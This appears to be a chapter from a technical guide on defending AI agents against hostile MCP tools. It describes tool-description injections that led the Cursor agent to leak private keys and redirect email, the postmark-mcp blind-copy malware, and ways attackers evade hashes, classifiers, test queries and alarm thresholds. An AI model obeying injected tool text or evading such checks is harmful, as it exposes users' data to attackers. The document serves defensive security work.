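In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs described a "rug pull", in which a server changes a tool's description after the user has approved it. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) reports two experiments with the coding agent Cursor. In one, hidden instructions in the description of a tool that supposedly added two numbers made the agent send the user's private keys to the tool's server. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog did not show the full input. In the other experiment, the description of the same kind of tool made the agent redirect emails that it sent with a different, trusted tool.

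Both experiments used descriptions that were malicious from the start, so they show the effect of a poisoned description but did not test a switch from a harmless description to a malicious one. The switch needs no further technical step, because the server supplies the description and can send a new one at any time.

Microsoft's incident-response team described in 2026 how a tool could turn harmful in a finance department. An outside tool checks suppliers' bank details. An update leaves its name and visible summary unchanged but adds hidden instructions to its description for the agent to attach a summary of 30 unpaid invoices to each request. When an analyst next asks a routine question, the answer looks normal, but the agent also sends the invoice summary to the vendor's server. The agent has permission to take every one of these steps. Microsoft says that attackers used such techniques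 in 2026 but names no affected organisation.

One real case is postmark-mcp, a package from September 2025 that let agents send email through the service Postmark. According to the security company Koi, the first 15 versions worked properly, but version 1.0.16 added a line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address belonging to the developer. OSV's malware entry *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) also dates the change to that version. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package, which imitated its name.

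ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) says the package was uploaded on 15 September and the malicious version was released on 17 September. That left little time for the package to earn trust, although Koi writes that such a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious. The scale is also uncertain. Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day through the package, based on 1,500 downloads a week and guesses about how many users were active. The email company Paubox puts the total at 1,643 downloads.

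No check on the returned output would have caught the theft. The agent called the tool to send an email, and the tool sent it and correctly reported success. The harm came from something else the tool did, so detecting it required evidence from outside the response.

### Hashing descriptions and pinning versions

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a text, and changing even one letter of the text gives a different hash. When a person approves a tool, the harness can store a hash of its name, description and schemas. It can then recompute the hash whenever it fetches the tool list, and block any tool whose hash has changed until someone reads the new text.

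This would stop a rug pull, but Shaikh and Montaruli found that none of the frameworks did it. They reported the gap to the maintainers of MCP's development kit, who rejected the report and said the right protection was "host-side review of tool calls, not a notification the attacker controls". The maintainers are right that a notification from the server is no protection, because a hostile server can choose not to send it. But hashing doesn't need a notification, because the harness makes the comparison itself.

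Most alarms from hashing will be harmless. trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description* reports that they come mainly from maintainers rewording descriptions in routine updates. If reviewers see many of these, they may start approving changes without reading them. It helps to show reviewers only the altered words and whether the tool's version changed at the same time.

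Hashing also has more serious gaps. It doesn't detect instructions that were already in the description at approval, problems in what the tool returns, or changes in behaviour that leave the description the same. Koi reports that the blind copy was the only change in postmark-mcp 1.0.16, so the description's hash would have matched.

A scanner can check a tool's description for suspicious text when the tool is approved. Shaikh and Montaruli built one that checks for commands, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of their 45 attacks and flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions (7.2%). Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that recommended another tool, such as a better one for reading text files. The attacks it missed were outside the description, in another language, or worded as a policy instead of a command.

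Pinning means installing one reviewed version and refusing automatic updates. It would have protected anyone who had pinned postmark-mcp to version 1.0.15, but not anyone who first installed the package after the change. It also delays security fixes, and it doesn't work for remote tools, because the vendor can replace the code on its own server.

Reviewing a tool's origin and code covers some of these gaps. Postmark had not published an MCP server on npm, the site that distributed the package, so checking Postmark's official documentation would have raised doubts about every version. *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents* (2026) has a language model compare a tool's description with its code and report any mismatch. An undisclosed blind copy is such a mismatch, although the paper's test cases put the attack in the description, not the code.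 The method needs the source code, which vendors of remote tools seldom provide.

### Classifiers that scan results

A harness can check each tool result for hidden instructions with a classifier trained on prompt injections. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested 15 such classifiers on results from two simulated environments, AgentDojo (office work, travel, banking and chat) and τ-bench (customer service). Liu replayed correct tool calls to get harmless results, then planted attack text in the data and replayed the same calls.

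The table shows six of the classifiers, with false alarms at each one's default threshold. The last two columns show the share of attacks caught when Liu set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless results.

| Classifier | Harmless results flagged, AgentDojo | Harmless tasks with a flag, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
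| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% |

Many false alarms came from results that contained no instructions. PIGuard gave the message "Password updated." its highest possible score. A classifier that raised many false alarms in one environment usually raised many in the other, but its detection rate in one was a poor predictor of its detection rate in the other.

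Published scores can mislead for the same reason. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, a public set of injected emails, tables and code, but its training data included 1,116 examples from that set. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent environments after training on text that resembled tool results. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) also shows how easy tests can mislead, since two classifiers caught all three blatant examples used as controls but none of 19 more realistic sets of text.

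Even with a 1% false-alarm rate, a long task with 20 harmless results has about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the flags are independent. A developer should therefore measure false alarms on recorded results from the agent's own tools and count the tasks they would interrupt.

The harness can let the agent continue the task after a tool result is flagged. *RAISED* (2026) describes a set-up that replaces the whole result with a short notice that it contained a suspected injection. This also removes the useful data, which an attacker could exploit. For example, a seller could plant suspicious text in a review on a competitor's listing so that agents never see the listing.

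The classifiers were weakest on instructions to do something harmless but unrelated to the user's task. Apart from PIGuard, which was trained on similar examples, none caught more than 39% of these.

### Treating results as data without authority

A developer can tell the model to treat tool results as information and never as instructions. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), such a warning made no detectable difference. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, made the call the attacker wanted in 20 of 144 runs without the warning and 18 of 144 with it. Larger models may respond better, but a warning still depends on the model following it.

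The harness can enforce limits on what an agent does after reading outside text. A March 2026 post by the Model Context Protocol maintainers discusses one such rule. Once the agent has read outside text, the harness marks the session as tainted and requires a person's approval for any action that could send data out. The rule builds on the programmer Simon Willison's observation that data theft becomes possible when an agent can read private data, reads text from outsiders, and can send messages out.

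The harness needs a record of which tools read outside text and which can send data. MCP tools can carry labels that cover some of this, but a hostile server can label a tool that deletes files as read-only, so the developer has to classify the tools without relying on those labels. The rule can also ask for approval too often, because an agent that reads email or web pages is tainted almost at once. People who must approve every message may stop checking what they approve.

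Strict schemas help when a tool returns structured data. If the harness passes on only a whole number between 0 and 400 from the stock-lookup tool, the result can't contain a hidden sentence. A tool that returns web pages or emails can't have such a schema.

None of these measures stops false information. If an attacker changes the stock count from 30 to 120, the agent can treat the number purely as data and still cancel a delivery.

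### Watching network traffic and side effects

A harness can run a tool in a sandbox, a restricted environment that allows connections only to approved addresses. The sandbox blocks the tool from sending files to an unapproved server, and a log of attempted connections records the attempt. The sandbox would not have blocked the theft in Microsoft's example, because the invoices went to the tool vendor's server, which the company had approved. To catch that theft, a monitor has to check the content of each request, for example for account numbers or fields the tool doesn't need. Microsoft recommends this inspection and alerts when an agent contacts a new address.

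Checking which servers the tool contacted would probably not have caught postmark-mcp either. The tool added an extra recipient to each email, so Postmark's own service delivered the copy and the tool contacted only the server it was supposed to. The evidence was in the email logs, where both Koi and Postmark told users to look. A harness could automate this check by comparing the recipients in the agent's request with those in the log of sent mail. One test email would have exposed the extra address, as long as the harness got the log from the email service and not from the tool.

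Decoy data can reveal a leak that ordinary monitoring misses. An engineer puts a fake password or a unique phrase where no task needs it and sets an alarm for any request that contains it. Shaikh and Montaruli used a planted secret this way to confirm theft. A tool could avoid the alarm by encoding the decoy before sending it. Also, nobody outside the vendor can see what the vendor's server does with data it received legitimately.

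### What the July 2026 MCP revision changed

The revision of 28 July 2026 made some of these checks easier and created new ways to leak data. Its main change was to remove sessions, so each request now stands alone. The Model Context Protocol changelog includes several changes that matter here:

- **Tool lists.** A server may not show different tools to different connections, though it may vary the list by the user's permissions, and it should keep the tools in a stable order. Two connections with the same permissions should therefore give the same hash.
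- **Tool names in headers.** Each web request names the tool in its header. As the Model Context Protocol announcement points out, a gateway between agents and servers can use this to decide which calls to allow without reading their contents, so an operator can block one suspect tool everywhere.
- **Credentials.** A client must not reuse credentials from one authorisation server with another.
- **Caching.** Lists and stored documents must state how long they stay fresh and whether shared caches may keep them. If a server wrongly marks a private document as public, a cache could return it to another customer.

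Without sessions, a server that needs to remember something, such as a shopping basket, gives the agent an identifier to include in later calls. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) warns that this identifier is ordinary text in the conversation, so an injection could plant one or reveal an existing one. The Agentic AI Foundation advises that one user's basket identifier should never work for another user. A tester with two dummy accounts can check this by using one account's identifier from the other, which should produce an error.

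The revision did not add hashes or signatures to tool definitions. According to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a proposal to make servers publish a hash for every tool was still open on 1 May.

### When an attacker knows the checks

Accidental faults occur independently of the tests that might catch them, but an attacker can design output to pass those tests. A hostile tool's answers only have to be consistent with one another, like the invented catalogue that satisfies the count identity.

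Test queries can also fail because a hostile vendor recognises them. In the earlier example, the retailer asks about a made-up warehouse at 06:00 every day. A vendor who noticed the pattern could return zero for that query and false counts for the rest. The earlier calculation of how many random queries it takes to find a fault assumes that the tool treats tests like any other request, so sending thousands of tests makes no difference if the vendor can recognise them. Tests should therefore come at irregular times and from ordinary accounts, and they should resemble real requests.

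An attacker can also stay below an alarm threshold. CUSUM can miss a small rise in the flag rate, so a vendor who knew its settings could falsify a small share of results for months, perhaps choosing the results that mattered most.

An attacker can keep trying different texts until one gets past a classifier. The best classifier in Liu's AgentDojo test missed 17.8% of attacks. If an attacker tries ten texts and each independently has that chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is $1 - 0.822^{10} \approx 86\%$. The agent might still ignore a text that passes. However, if a classifier is free to download, an attacker can test variations on it in private and use only those that pass, so Liu treats the measured detection rates as upper limits.

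Restrictions on what a tool can do are harder to get around because they don't depend on recognising an attack. If a tool can connect to only one server and can't read the customer database, an attacker gains little from knowing those rules. Independent evidence is also hard to fake. Even if a vendor makes all its counts consistent, a physical count of the boxes in the warehouse can show that they're wrong.

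### Responding to a hostile tool

After an accident, the goal is to keep work going, but an attack requires stopping the tool from doing more harm and finding out what it has already done.

| Decision | Accidental fault | Suspected attack |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the call | Once, if it only reads data | No, because each call may send the attacker more data |
| Send test queries | Yes | Only to an isolated copy with fake data |
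| Credentials | Keep them | Revoke every key the tool held or could read |
| The software | Update it or return to an older version | Save a copy, then remove it |
| The agent's run | Continue without the bad value | Stop it and start again without any of the tool's text |
| Other tools | Check those that share its data | Also review what the agent did with them |

The last row is based on the Cursor experiment in which one tool's description changed how the agent used another. The agent sent the harmful emails through the trusted tool, so a review of the malicious tool's calls would have missed them.

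An organisation should preserve evidence early because it can disappear. After Koi contacted postmark-mcp's developer, the developer deleted the package from npm, but copies already on users' machines continued to forward emails. The organisation should disconnect the tool from the network, save the installed package, its descriptions and the call logs, and only then uninstall it. It should revoke keys without waiting to collect evidence, since revoking them doesn't erase anything on the machine.

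The tool's own keys may not be the only ones to replace. Postmark told users to consider changing any passwords or other credentials they had emailed while the malicious version was installed. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, adds that an operator can't effectively revoke a key that a server loaded at startup and still holds in memory. Having the server fetch a short-lived key for each call limits this problem. Stopping the server's process removes its copy of the key, but not any copy the attacker has taken.

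It may not be clear at first whether a fault is an attack or an accident. Text addressed to the agent, a connection to an unknown address, an extra recipient, or a tool description that changes without a new version are reasons to assume an attack. If that assumption is wrong, the organisation loses some time and has to issue new keys, but wrongly assuming an accident leaves the attacker with working access. The stock-lookup tool showed none of these signs, so it was reasonable for the retailer to keep testing it while the vendor repaired the filter.
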